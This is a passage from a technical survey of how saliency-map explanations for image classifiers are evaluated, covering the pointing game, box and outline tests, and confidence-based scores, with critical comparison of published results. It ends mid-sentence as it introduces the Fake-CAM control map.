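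Zhang and colleagues added the 15-pixel tolerance to be fair to CAM, whose map had only 7 cells along the shorter side of the image. If that side is 224 pixels long, each cell covers 32 pixels, so the centre of a cell can be 16 pixels away, horizontally or vertically, from the evidence that activated it. The tolerance roughly cancels this error, but it applies to every method and makes small objects much easier to hit. It increases the area that counts as a hit from 1,600 to about 4,700 pixels for a box of 40 by 40 pixels, but by only about a third for a box of 200 by 200 pixels.

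Scoring with boxes is also lenient, since a point on the wall behind a chair counts as a hit if it lies inside the chair's box. For COCO, Zhang and colleagues used object outlines instead.

The pointing game module in Facebook's TorchRay skips a class in an image if the VOC annotators flagged every box of that class as "difficult". If at least one box is unflagged, a point on any object of the class counts as a hit, including the flagged ones. A re-implementation that scored the skipped cases would probably report lower accuracies, because the flag marks objects that are hard to recognise.

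The difficult subset is unrelated to that flag. Its size limit, a quarter of the image, applies to the total area of the target class's boxes. The subset consists of image-class pairs, so the same photograph can be included for one class but not another. For example, a photograph of a small cat on a sofa that fills the frame is included only for "cat".

### Maps without a single highest point

Some maps have many equally high points. To get a single peak from their near-binary masks, Fong and colleagues add up four of them, covering 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the image. A location inside all four masks gets a 4, and one inside only the largest gets a 1. They then blur the sum with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 9% of the image's shorter side, or about 20 pixels when that side is 224 pixels. The highest point then tends to lie well inside the region that the masks share.

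Fong and colleagues chose smaller areas for COCO, from 1.8% to 10%, because its objects are smaller. The conversion therefore uses some knowledge of typical object sizes in each dataset, while Grad-CAM does not.

Ties also occur in methods that score whole patches of an image, and the rule for handling them can determine the result. LIME and KernelSHAP give a single value to each superpixel (a patch of similar neighbouring pixels), so hundreds or thousands of pixels can share the maximum. Quantus counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) examined this rule on ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs with object outlines. Drawing one of the tied pixels at random instead removed most of the advantage that LIME and KernelSHAP had over the other methods.

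### Averaging over classes

The final score is the mean of the class accuracies:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{c=1}^{20} \frac{\text{hits}_c}{\text{hits}_c + \text{misses}_c}$$

Pooling all the trials can give a very different result from averaging the class accuracies. Suppose a method scores 90 hits in 100 trials for one class and 5 in 10 for another. The class accuracies are 90% and 50%, so their mean is 70%. Pooling the trials gives 95 hits in 110, or 86.4%.

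Averaging over classes keeps the many images of people from dominating the score, but each sheep trial then moves the score about 20 times as much as each person trial. The rare classes therefore contribute a large part of the score's sampling error. Papers should state whether they average over classes or over trials, because "accuracy" could mean either.

### The 2016 results and the 2019 re-run

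Zhang and colleagues tested three networks: VGG-16, GoogLeNet and CNN-S, an improved version of AlexNet. Their contrastive method, c-MWP, had the highest accuracy on all three, although on CNN-S it beat the plain gradient by only 0.1 points on the full test set. On GoogLeNet it scored 85.1% on the full test set and 72.3% on the difficult subset. CAM came second with 80.8% and 61.9%.

Most of this lead came from the contrastive step, in which c-MWP subtracts a map for "not this class". Without this step, Excitation Backprop scored 60.4% on the difficult subset with GoogLeNet, slightly less than the plain gradient's 61.4%. Zhang and colleagues also added the step to deconvolution, which raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 67.7%. The step made no difference to CAM, because CAM's map for "not this class" is its ordinary map with the signs reversed, and subtracting that does not move the highest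 point.

In 2019 Fong and colleagues re-implemented the methods in TorchRay and ran them on Zhang and colleagues' networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first on all cases and then on the difficult subset.

| Method | VGG-16, 2016 | VGG-16, 2019 | ResNet-50, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre (control) | 69.5 / 42.6 | 69.6 / 42.4 | 69.6 / 42.4 |
| Gradient | 76.0 / 56.8 | 76.3 / 56.9 | 72.3 / 56.8 |
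| Deconvolution | 75.5 / 52.8 | 67.5 / 44.2 | 68.6 / 44.7 |
| Guided backpropagation | not listed | 75.9 / 53.0 | 77.2 / 59.4 |
| Excitation Backprop (MWP) | 76.9 / 55.1 | 77.1 / 56.6 | 84.4 / 70.8 |
| c-MWP | 80.0 / 66.8 | 79.9 / 66.5 | 90.7 / 82.1 |
| RISE | not listed | 86.9 / 75.1 | 86.4 / 78.8 |
| Grad-CAM | not listed | 86.6 / 74.0 | 90.4 / 82.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | not listed | 88.0 / 76.1 | 88.9 / 78.7 |

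Always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.6% on the full set, so a method that scores 76% is only a little better than one that ignores both the image and the network. Deconvolution scores below the centre baseline on the full set with both networks, but beats it by about two points on the difficult subset. In the 2016 results, layer-wise relevance propagation on CNN-S scored below the baseline on both the full set (68.1%) and the difficult subset (41.3%).

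The gaps between methods are wider on the difficult subset, largely because the control scores lower there, which leaves more room for improvement. With VGG-16, Grad-CAM beats the gradient by 10 points on all cases and by 17 on the difficult subset. But the gradient covers 22% of the distance from the control's score to 100% on all cases and 25% on the difficult subset, while Grad-CAM covers 56% and 55%. By this measure, the difficult subset adds little to the comparison of these two methods.

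The difficult subset can separate methods that score the same on the full test. The gradient from the best layer of VGG-16 matches Grad-CAM on the full test, but in tests by Rebuffi and colleagues it scored 66.4% on the difficult subset, against 74.0% for Grad-CAM. A method can do well on the full test by finding the main object regardless of the target class, but this often fails when the target is small and another class is present.

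The ranking of the methods depends on the network. Extremal perturbations rank first with VGG-16 and third with ResNet-50, while c-MWP rises from fourth to first. The networks' classification accuracies are too close to explain this. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) reports top-1 accuracies for TorchRay's VOC networks of 87.18% with VGG-16 and 87.96% with ResNet-50, yet c-MWP's pointing game score is almost 11 points higher with ResNet-50.

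### Why the deconvolution figures differ

With VGG-16, deconvolution fell from 75.5% and 52.8% in 2016 to 67.5% and 44.2% in 2019. The other four rows that appear in both tables changed by at most 1.5 points. The score for the image centre, which depends only on the images, the boxes and the scoring rules, hardly changed. The networks were also the same, so the difference must come from how the two groups computed the deconvolution maps.

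The gap most likely exists because the two groups used the same name for different methods. Zhang and colleagues say they used an improved version of deconvolution, and they cite the same paper by Springenberg and colleagues that Fong and colleagues cite for guided backpropagation. TorchRay lists guided backpropagation separately, and Facebook describes the library's deconvolution module as an implementation of the original method. The 2016 figures for "deconvolution" also almost match the 2019 figures for guided backpropagation, which are 75.9% and 53.0%. Neither paper makes this connection, so this is an inference, but it accounts for the whole gap.

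The match is less close for ResNet-50. Petsiuk and colleagues list 73.0% for deconvolution, a figure from Zhang and colleagues' later work, while TorchRay gives 77.2% for guided backpropagation and 68.6% for deconvolution. But other methods changed by similar amounts, with the gradient rising from 65.8% to 72.3% and Excitation Backprop from 80.9% to 84.4%. Something else in the set-up must therefore have changed between the two sets of results.

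RISE, by contrast, scored lower in the re-run, at 86.4% on ResNet-50. Petsiuk and colleagues had measured 88.9%, averaged over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.6, using 8,000 random masks per image for this network. The 2.5-point difference is too large to attribute to the random masks alone, and it would be enough to move RISE from fourth place to third in the 2019 table.

### Results since 2019

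The highest VOC scores in these comparisons, 91.2% on all cases and 83.8% on the difficult subset, are from 2020. Rebuffi and colleagues got them by combining the maps that gradient × input produces at several layers of ResNet-50. The best single layer scored 90.2% and 81.9%. They tried four ways of weighting the layers, each with both a sum and a product of the maps, and report the best combination. If they chose it by its score on the test images, the figures are slightly too high. Even as reported, the gain over c-MWP's 90.7% on all cases is only half a point.

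*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that one of its own methods, which needs only the network's inputs and outputs, performs best on VOC with VGG-16. It calls this surprising, since one might expect methods with access to the network's internals to do better. RISE, which also lacks that access, had already beaten Grad-CAM on VGG-16 in the 2019 re-run, by 0.3 points on all cases and 1.1 on the difficult subset.

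The 2026 results in *Playing the network backward* use ImageNet-S, so they can't be placed in the VOC table, but they show how much a map's resolution can matter. When every map was averaged over blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, the leading methods' results moved closer together. On ResNet-50, the top group was Grad-CAM, LayerCAM (a relative of Grad-CAM that keeps a separate weight for each location) and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. On VGG-16, two configurations of the paper's own method were not significantly worse than Grad-CAM++, the best of the existing methods. Some of the differences in the usual tables may therefore come from the resolution of the maps.

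The pointing game on VOC still separates weak methods from strong ones. With ResNet-50, deconvolution, the gradient and guided backpropagation score between 68% and 78%, while the better methods score between 84% and 91%. But the game no longer ranks the best methods reliably, since Grad-CAM, c-MWP and the combined gradient × input are within one percentage point of each other on all cases and within two on the difficult subset.

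A harder dataset does not obviously solve this. On COCO, where pointing at the image centre scores only 27.8%, Fong and colleagues' four best methods with ResNet-50 score between 54.7% and 58.5%. That is a spread of 3.8 points, compared with 4.3 points for the same four methods on VOC, even though COCO leaves far more room for improvement.

### The rest of the map

The pointing game scores a map only by the location of its highest point. A map with a sharp peak on the dog and nothing elsewhere gets the same score as one with that peak and high values all over the sofa. Zhang and colleagues chose this design to test how well a map singles out the target in a crowded scene, without requiring a method to highlight the object's full extent. Using only the highest point also needs very little processing, so they could compare very different kinds of maps without choosing a threshold for each.

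Scoring only the highest point is a reasonable way to compare a speckled gradient map with a smooth CAM map, because any threshold would suit one better than the other. However, the score doesn't measure how well the map covers the object. c-MWP, which led the 2016 table, does poorly at drawing a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs.

Selvaraju and colleagues object that the game measures only precision, because it uses maps only for classes that are in the picture. In their version, each of the network's five most probable classes gets a map, and a method can reject a class if the map's highest value is below a threshold. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% on this test and c-MWP scored 60.30%. c-MWP's construction may explain part of the gap, because it almost always leaves some positive values in the map, even for an absent class. But the test also reintroduces a threshold, which the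 original game avoided.

Other variants use more of the map. The energy-based pointing game divides the sum of the map's values inside the box by their sum over the whole image. Gu and colleagues had found the original game too forgiving. Following them, *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) scores all the points above a threshold that keeps a chosen share of the map's total. Guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM combined with guided backpropagation) was more accurate than the paper's own method when this share was below 67%, and less accurate when it was above. The ranking of two methods can therefore depend on how much of each map is scored.

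### Objects the network did not recognise

Each method must also produce a map for every annotated class, even if the network gave that class almost no probability. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule to measure how well the maps locate a named object, separately from the classifier's accuracy. It also gives every method the same set of trials.

The classifier's accuracy still affects the results, even though the pointing game ignores it. When the network fails to detect an object, a hit is partly luck, and we learn little about the method from a miss. The VOC networks' top-1 accuracy of about 87% does not show how often this happens, because it covers only the highest-scoring class. Most objects in the difficult subset are not the most prominent thing in the image.

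Very small class scores affect some methods more than others. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019) introduces I-GOS, which uses optimisation to find a mask. In the paper's pointing game on 2,000 VOC test images, VGG-16 gave some annotated classes very small scores, which greatly affected the mask search for both I-GOS and an earlier mask-based method. Grad-CAM can still assign a highest point when the class score is tiny, and that point may well land on an object.

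*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Relative Sectional Propagation* (2020) reports the score twice, once over all the annotated classes and once over only those the network predicted. This is a good solution because the first score stays comparable with older tables and the second leaves out the trials in which the network missed the object. If a method clearly leads on the first score but not on the second, its advantage lies in objects the network did not recognise, for which the right map is unclear.

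### Networks that rely on the background

Petsiuk and colleagues have a more basic objection, which applies to any test of localisation. If a network recognises a car by the road, a map that faithfully highlights the road counts as a miss in the pointing game.

Zhang and colleagues' own paper includes two maps that may be accurate, but that the pointing game would count as misses if the highest point was well outside the target. The first is a map for "sink" that highlights the faucet, because faucets and sinks usually appear together. Zhang and colleagues present it as a typical failure. The second is a map for "father" that mostly highlights the child, produced by a network trained to predict the tags of stock photographs. They treat this one as a finding that the network's learned concept of a father depends on the presence of a child.

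The best reply to this objection is that only the map's highest point counts. A network may use the road, the sky and the buildings as evidence for "car", and a faithful map will still score a hit as long as some part of the car matters more than any of these. The objection applies only when some part of the background matters more than every part of the object. Petsiuk and colleagues themselves accept that a good explanation should score highly if the network has learned to rely on objects. Researchers can test whether the network relies on objects without using a saliency map, for example by blanking out the object in one copy of an image and the background in another, then comparing how much the network's confidence drops.

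All the methods in a table also explain the same network, so its use of the background lowers the score of every faithful method. This makes the comparison fairer, but a method that highlights objects regardless of what the network uses still has an advantage. In the extreme case, the output of a separate object detector, submitted as a saliency map, would probably beat every method in the table without containing any information about the classifier.

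The objection is therefore most serious near the top of the table. Suppose that in 6% of cases the network's strongest evidence lies outside the target's boxes. A perfectly faithful method would then score 94%, and a method that always marked the object would score 100%. Grad-CAM and c-MWP miss about 9% of the VOC cases with ResNet-50, and the scores don't show how many of those misses are errors and how many correctly mark background that the network used. A new method that raised the score from 91% to 95% might have better maps, or it might mark the object even when the network relied on the background.

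Low scores are easier to interpret. If blanking out the object destroys the network's confidence and blanking out the background does not, a method whose maps often peak on the background is poor. For other cases, researchers need images in which they know where the evidence is, such as the grids of photographs Rao and colleagues used. In these grids, a map can get credit for marking the background as long as it is in the right photograph.

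## Scoring maps against object boxes and outlines on ImageNet

The pointing game uses only the highest point in a map. To test whether a map covers the whole object, researchers turn the map into a bounding box and compare it with the annotators' box. The ILSVRC2012 validation images suit this test because they all come with boxes.

### The box test

Zhang and colleagues ran the test with GoogLeNet on about 50,000 validation images:

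1. Compute the saliency map for the annotated class.
2. Multiply the map's mean value by a factor α, and keep the locations above this threshold.
3. Draw the tightest box around everything kept.
4. Compute the overlap between this box and the annotated one, and count an error if it is under 0.5.

The overlap measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

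$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(P \cap B)}{\text{area}(P \cup B)}$$

Suppose the annotated box $B$ is 100 by 100 pixels, and the predicted box $P$ is the same size but 20 pixels too far right and 20 too low. They share 80 × 80 = 6,400 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 6,400 = 13,600, so the IoU is 0.47 and the image counts as an error. If the shift were 10 pixels in each direction, the IoU would be 0.68 and the image would count as correct.

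A predicted box that lies wholly inside the annotated box counts as correct only if it covers at least half of the annotated box's area. If the annotated box around a dog is 150 by 100 pixels and the map marks only the head, giving a predicted box of 50 by 50, the IoU is 2,500/15,000, or 0.17. The same map would count as a hit in the pointing game.

### Why MWP and c-MWP change places

The contrastive version of Excitation Backprop, c-MWP, had the highest pointing game accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' paper, but its error in their box test was 57.0%, compared with 38.7% for the plain version, MWP. The table lists each method's box error and its pointing game accuracy on the full VOC test set, both measured with GoogLeNet.

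| Method | Best α | Box error, ImageNet (%) | Pointing game accuracy, VOC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MWP | 1.5 | 38.7 | 79.3 |
| Gradient | 5.0 | 41.6 | 79.3 |
| Deconvolution | 4.5 | 41.6 | 74.3 |
| CAM | 1.0 | 48.1 | 80.8 |
| c-MWP | 0.0 | 57.0 | 85.1 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1.0 | 57.8 | 72.8 |

Zhang and colleagues explain that the box test favours maps that cover the whole dominant object, while c-MWP usually highlights only its most distinctive part. The subtraction that removes the zebra from the map for "elephant" also removes the parts of the elephant that look like any other large animal. The best α for c-MWP supports this explanation, since it was zero, the lowest value they tried. This setting keeps every location with a positive value, yet the resulting box was presumably still too small for many objects.

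Another experiment in the same paper supports this. Zhang and colleagues used the maps to choose which image region a caption phrase refers to, from candidates that a separate program had outlined. MWP's first choice was right for 28.5% of the phrases and c-MWP's for 26.2%. For objects that covered less than a quarter of the image, c-MWP did better, with 21.2% right against MWP's 15.0%. Highlighting only a small area is therefore less of a disadvantage when the object is small and something else supplies the outline.

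MWP's result also matched the 38.8% that Zhang and colleagues quote for Feedback. With 50,000 images, the standard error is about 0.2 points, so the two methods are indistinguishable on accuracy. MWP is much simpler, because Feedback modifies the network and needs 10 to 50 forward and backward passes per map.

### Thresholds tuned on annotated boxes

Zhang and colleagues tuned α separately for each method on held-out images. This allows a fair comparison between different kinds of map, but it makes the boxes depend partly on annotations. Inconsistent tuning produced several years of apparent progress in weakly supervised object localisation, a related field in which researchers train a classifier on image labels alone and then use its maps to find objects.

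Most of these methods keep CAM's formula but change how the network is trained so that the maps cover more of the object. Hide-and-Seek (HaS) hides random patches of the training images, and CutMix pastes in patches from other images. ACoL and ADL erase the features the network relies on most, and SPG trains extra branches to separate foreground from background. On ImageNet, the best published accuracy rose from 43.6% for CAM to 48.7%.

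*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) concluded that these gains were illusory. The papers had chosen their thresholds in different ways. CAM kept everything above 20% of the map's maximum, and CutMix kept everything above 15%. SPG used a grid search to find its threshold, and HaS used one picked after looking at a few example images. Several papers had also compared settings on the test images. All of these practices use information about where the objects are, which the task is supposed to exclude.

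A fixed threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a map has the value 1 on a duck's head, 0.1 on its body and 0 elsewhere. A threshold of 0.2 gives a box around the head. Taking the square root of every value raises the body to 0.32, so the box now encloses the whole duck, although the ranking of locations hasn't changed. Choe and colleagues found that HaS and ACoL spread their maps in a similar way, without necessarily improving the box at the best threshold.

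They therefore scored every method at whichever threshold gave it the highest accuracy on the test set, which was 10,000 ILSVRC2012 validation images. They chose each method's other settings from 30 random tries, judged on the same 10 images per class with object boxes from a separate collection, ImageNetV2. They counted only whether the box was right. Many earlier papers had also required the predicted class to be right, so a better classifier could be mistaken for better localisation.

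Choe, Oh and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), the extended version of the paper, with two main changes. They averaged accuracy over IoU thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and they tested the final network instead of the best one saved during training. The figures below are percentages averaged over three networks.

| Method | First version | Extended version |
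|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 62.4 |
| HaS | 63.4 | 62.6 |
| ACoL | 62.1 | 61.2 |
| SPG | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| ADL | 62.1 | 61.7 |
| CutMix | 63.8 | 62.2 |
| Centre of the image (control) | 52.5 | 48.9 |
| Trained on 10 boxed images per class | 66.3 | 65.6 |

At most 0.3 points of the published five-point gain remain, and a different method leads in each version. The standard error of a single accuracy on 10,000 images is about half a point, so there is no good evidence that any of the five methods improves on CAM.

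The control, a blob at the centre of every image, has an accuracy of 52.5%. In Zhang and colleagues' 2016 test, CAM's accuracy was lower, at 51.9% (an error of 48.1%), and c-MWP's was 43.0%. The comparison is rough because the two groups drew their boxes by slightly different rules, but some of the methods in the 2016 table may do no better than guessing the middle of the picture.

The last row shows a network that Choe and colleagues trained directly on the images with box annotations, which the other methods used only for tuning. It outperforms every other method in the table, but it was not designed to explain a classifier.

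One weakness of the study is its short training schedule. ADL reached only 39.2% on a dataset of bird photographs, compared with a published 52.4%, and Choe and colleagues attribute the gap to fewer training passes. Some methods might have done better with more training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, still lists CAM as the best method on average, but its table is adapted from Choe and colleagues' results, so it isn't independent evidence. *MinMaxCAM* (2021), which introduces another method for covering more of the object, adopted their scores and their argument against fixed thresholds.

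The extended version also scored several gradient methods, using object outlines from the OpenImages dataset. The score is average precision, which summarises, across all thresholds, what share of the marked pixels belong to the object and what share of the object is marked. CAM scored 60.5%, integrated gradients 57.5% and the plain gradient 54.8%. In the 2016 box test, the gradient had done better than CAM. The difference may be partly because a few bright points along an object's edges are enough to produce a good box, while a good outline score also requires marking the interior. The two tests also used different networks and images.

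### When no threshold can work

Choe and colleagues also prove that some maps cannot yield the right region at any threshold. Suppose that 95% of the image patches showing a duck's head come from photographs labelled "duck", as do 60% of those showing water and 50% of those showing webbed feet. A map with these values would correctly show how strongly each patch indicates a duck, but any threshold low enough to include the feet would also include the water. Thresholding recovers the object exactly only if every part of the object indicates the class at least as strongly as any part of the background.

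This makes the box test harder on faithful maps than the pointing game is. Background evidence lowers a map's box score if it outranks even the weakest part of the object, but it lowers the pointing game score only if it outranks every part. Choe and colleagues suggest weakening the link between water and the label by adding photographs of water without ducks to the training set. That changes the network, so it doesn't help someone who wants to explain an existing one.

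### The share of the map inside the box

The energy-based pointing game, which Wang and colleagues introduced with Score-CAM, needs no threshold, because it only measures the share of the map's total inside the box. *SS-CAM* gives the formula as

$$\text{Proportion} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j) \in \text{box}} L^c_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j) \in \text{box}} L^c_{ij} + \sum_{(i,j) \notin \text{box}} L^c_{ij}}$$

This score uses the whole map but does not measure how much of the object the map covers. Only values outside the box lower it. A map with all its values on the dog's nose scores 100%, the same as one that fills the dog's box evenly.

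The score also depends on how the map is rescaled. A map that is 1 inside a box covering a quarter of the image and 0 elsewhere scores 100%. Adding 0.2 everywhere leaves the ranking of pixels unchanged, but the inside now contributes 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.30 and the outside 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, so the score falls to 67%. Methods such as RISE, whose maps have background values above zero, lose points this way unless the evaluator subtracts the minimum first.

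Published differences on this score are tiny. *Shap-CAM* (2022), which weights feature maps using a formula from game theory, reports 39.95% for Grad-CAM, 40.10% for Score-CAM, 40.16% for Grad-CAM++ and 40.45% for its own method, using VGG-16 on 2,000 random ILSVRC2012 validation images. *SS-CAM* used the same kind of sample with three networks and found improvements on two of them, which it calls small. The *Shap-CAM* comparison also lacks a control, such as a uniform map. A uniform map would score the average share of the image that the boxes cover, which could be a substantial part of the 40% because ImageNet objects tend to be large.

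### Outlines and vision transformers

Papers on vision transformers often use the ImageNet segmentation benchmark, a set of ImageNet photographs with object outlines. The test treats the thresholded map as a prediction of which pixels belong to the object. Outlines exclude the background that falls in the corners of a box, but this test has an even stronger bias than the box test towards maps that fill the whole object.

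*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ViT-B/32, a transformer that cuts the image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. ViT-CX and TIS both mask or remove patches and measure the effect on the network. MDA, published in 2025, searches each image separately for the map with the best deletion and insertion scores. AHA, Schinagl and colleagues' own method, is a second network trained to produce maps that do well on those scores. The last column of the table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score (higher is better) for the same transformer on the full validation set.

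| Method | Mean average precision | IoU | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | 0.678 | 0.535 | 0.362 |
| TIS | 0.705 | 0.586 | 0.439 |
| MDA | 0.796 | 0.702 | 0.397 |
| AHA | 0.790 | 0.667 | 0.418 |

MDA does best on outlines, even though it divides a 224-pixel image into only 49 patches and assigns a value to each, while AHA assigns a value to each pixel. TIS is far behind both on outlines but ahead of both in the last column. The order in that column is also unsettled, because the results depend on the fill value and the choice of images.

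Schinagl and colleagues take AHA's segmentation result as confirmation that its maps reflect object locations rather than an artefact of training on deletion and insertion. But AHA builds its maps from the features of DINOv3, a large vision network trained separately from the classifier, so some of its accuracy in tracing objects may come from that network.

Another of their experiments shows how an outline test could mislead. They retrained a related transformer, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet with a white circle added to every training photograph of sunglasses, and its accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%. An AHA network trained on the original classifier at first produced a map that marked ordinary features of the class. The map moved to the circle only when they adjusted the network to the retrained classifier over a few steps. An outline test would probably have scored the first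 map higher.

### Training a network to have better maps

Training can also improve a network's saliency maps. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, examined one such training technique, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency. It adds a term to the training loss that rewards the network when flipping or cropping an image changes its Grad-CAM map in the same way, and it uses no object outlines.

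They used 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, with three types of tumour that radiologists had outlined. They trained a ResNet-50 with and without the extra term, in five rounds that each held out a different group of patients for testing. With the term, pointing game accuracy rose from 27.2% to 36.0%. The energy-based score, measured here as the share of the map inside the tumour's outline instead of a box, rose from 11.2% to 18.0%.

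The faithfulness scores did not all improve with localisation. Insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but deletion, where lower is better, worsened from 0.36 to 0.41. A third score, based on removing whole regions in order of importance, stayed at 0.57. Akter and colleagues conclude that researchers should report localisation and faithfulness separately and not treat a gain in one as a gain in the other.

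For pituitary tumours, both networks classified more than 94% of the scans correctly, yet less than 6% of the Grad-CAM map's total fell inside the tumour outline. Either the networks used other parts of the scan or Grad-CAM failed to show what they used. This distinction is especially important for this dataset because earlier work showed that the type of tumour can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour.

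The experiment covers one dataset, one architecture, one saliency method and one random seed. The changes in insertion and deletion scores are no larger than the standard deviations across the five rounds (0.06 to 0.07), so the experiment shows no consistent gain in faithfulness, though a small gain or loss remains possible. The two networks are also hard to compare because extra training may change how quickly confidence falls when pixels are removed, even if the maps are equally faithful to both.

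## Measuring confidence when the model sees only the highlighted region

Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced three faithfulness scores that need no boxes or outlines. They multiply each photograph by its saliency map, feed the masked image to the network, and measure how its confidence in the original prediction changes. Some loss is normal because the map also hides context. They reason that a map marking what the network relied on should preserve more of the confidence than a worse map would.

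### Average drop, increase in confidence and win rate

Let $Y_i$ be the confidence in the target class for the full image $i$, and $O_i$ the confidence for the masked image. Average drop is the mean percentage of confidence lost, with gains counted as zero:

$$\text{Average drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\; Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}$$

Increase in confidence, which later papers often call average increase, is the percentage of images whose confidence rises:

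$$\text{Increase in confidence} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[O_i > Y_i]$$

The win rate compares two methods, A and B. It is the percentage of images for which A's map costs the network less confidence than B's. Both maps start from the same full image, so A wins whenever its masked image gets the higher confidence:

$$\text{Win rate of A over B} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[O^A_i > O^B_i]$$

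Take three images:

| Image | Full-image confidence | Masked-image confidence | Drop | Increase? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 50% | no |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0% | yes |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 10% | no |

The average drop is (50 + 0 + 10)/3 = 20%, and confidence increases for one of the three images (33.3%). If gains could offset losses, the second image would contribute −20% and the average would fall to 13.3%.

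The win rate and the average drop can rank methods differently. Suppose another method's masked images get confidences of 0.44, 0.65 and 0.45. Its drops are 45%, 0% and 50%, so its average drop is worse, at 31.7%. But it has the higher win rate, because it wins on the first two images and the win rate ignores the size of each difference.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for average drop with the masked-image confidence in the denominator, presumably by mistake. This would make the first image's drop 100% instead of 50%.

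### Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM

Chattopadhyay and colleagues used the scores to compare their Grad-CAM++ with Grad-CAM on VGG-16. All figures are percentages for the validation images.

| | Average drop (lower is better) | Increase in confidence (higher is better) | Win rate (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILSVRC2012, Grad-CAM++ | 36.84 | 17.05 | 70.72 |
| ILSVRC2012, Grad-CAM | 46.56 | 13.42 | 29.28 |
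| VOC 2007, Grad-CAM++ | 19.53 | 18.96 | 61.47 |
| VOC 2007, Grad-CAM | 28.54 | 21.43 | 39.44 |

Grad-CAM++ leads on all three scores on ILSVRC2012. On VOC, Grad-CAM's increase score is about 2.5 points better, although the paper describes the VOC results as further evidence that Grad-CAM++ is superior. With 2,510 validation images, the standard error of each figure is about 0.8 points, so chance alone probably does not explain the gap.

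The shape of the maps might explain how a method can have both more increases in confidence and a larger average drop. Grad-CAM's maps tend to be narrower. In a photograph of a horse and its rider, a narrow map for "horse" hides more of the rider, which may raise the model's confidence in "horse". In another photograph, a narrow map may hide half the horse and greatly reduce that confidence.

The two VOC win rates also add up to 100.91, which should be impossible because the definition allows only one method to win on each image. About 23 ties counted as wins for both methods would explain the excess, but a typing error is just as plausible. The paper doesn't mention the discrepancy, which is too small to change the winner.

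### Later results on both datasets

Wang et al. and the *Shap-CAM* paper each report a new method with a lower average drop. Both use VGG-16 and limit how many pixels a map may leave visible. The ILSVRC2012 figures are for 2,000 random validation images. "Mask" is the method by Fong and Vedaldi that preceded extremal perturbations.

| Method | ILSVRC2012 drop | ILSVRC2012 increase | VOC 2007 drop | VOC 2007 increase |
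|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 63.5 | 5.29 | 45.3 | 10.7 |
| RISE | 47.0 | 14.0 | 31.3 | 18.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 47.8 | 19.6 | 28.5 | 21.4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.5 | 18.9 | 19.5 | 19.0 |
| Score-CAM | 31.5 | 30.6 | 15.6 | 28.9 |
| Shap-CAM | 28.0 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 32.7 |

The figures for the older methods probably come from earlier papers. On ILSVRC2012, all ten match Wang and colleagues' table to the last digit, which would be unlikely with a new random sample. On VOC, the figures for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are Chattopadhyay and colleagues' results, rounded. Those results came from the 2,510 validation images and a network from the Caffe Model Zoo, while *Shap-CAM* describes using a PyTorch network and the 5,011 training and validation images. The VOC columns therefore seem to mix at least two set-ups, which makes Shap-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM there hard to interpret.

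Score-CAM's average drop on VGG-16 and ILSVRC2012 varies even more between papers than Grad-CAM's. *Opti-CAM* (Zhang, Torres and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a method of the same name, reports the lowest value.

| Source | Score-CAM drop | Score-CAM increase | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Torres and colleagues | 13.5 | 41.7 | validation set |
| Poppi and colleagues | 26.13 | 24.75 | all 50,000 |
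| Wang and colleagues | 31.5 | 30.6 | 2,000, half the pixels muted |
| *IS-CAM* | 48.22 | 9.92 | 2,000 |
| *SS-CAM* | 90.07 | 0.60 | 2,000 |

Haofan Wang is the first author of both the Score-CAM and SS-CAM papers, so unfamiliarity with Score-CAM can't explain the last row. In the *SS-CAM* experiment, all six methods had confidence drops between 89% and 91%, and confidence rose for fewer than 1% of images. The network evidently recognised very little in the masked images from any method, so the test could hardly distinguish between the methods. The paper claims that SS-CAM is more faithful than Score-CAM, but one of SS-CAM's two versions beat Score-CAM on only 47.8% of the images.

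Even the ranking of Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ varies between studies. In Zhang, Torres and colleagues' results for VGG-16, Grad-CAM has the lower drop, 14.2% against 17.1%, and the higher increase, 40.6% against 33.4%. On ResNet-50 it leads by smaller margins. Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported the opposite ranking on ILSVRC2012 when they introduced Grad-CAM++.

### Fake-CAM

Fake-CAM, the uninformative control map that Poppi and colleagues built, does well on increase in confidence as well as on average drop. It works as follows:

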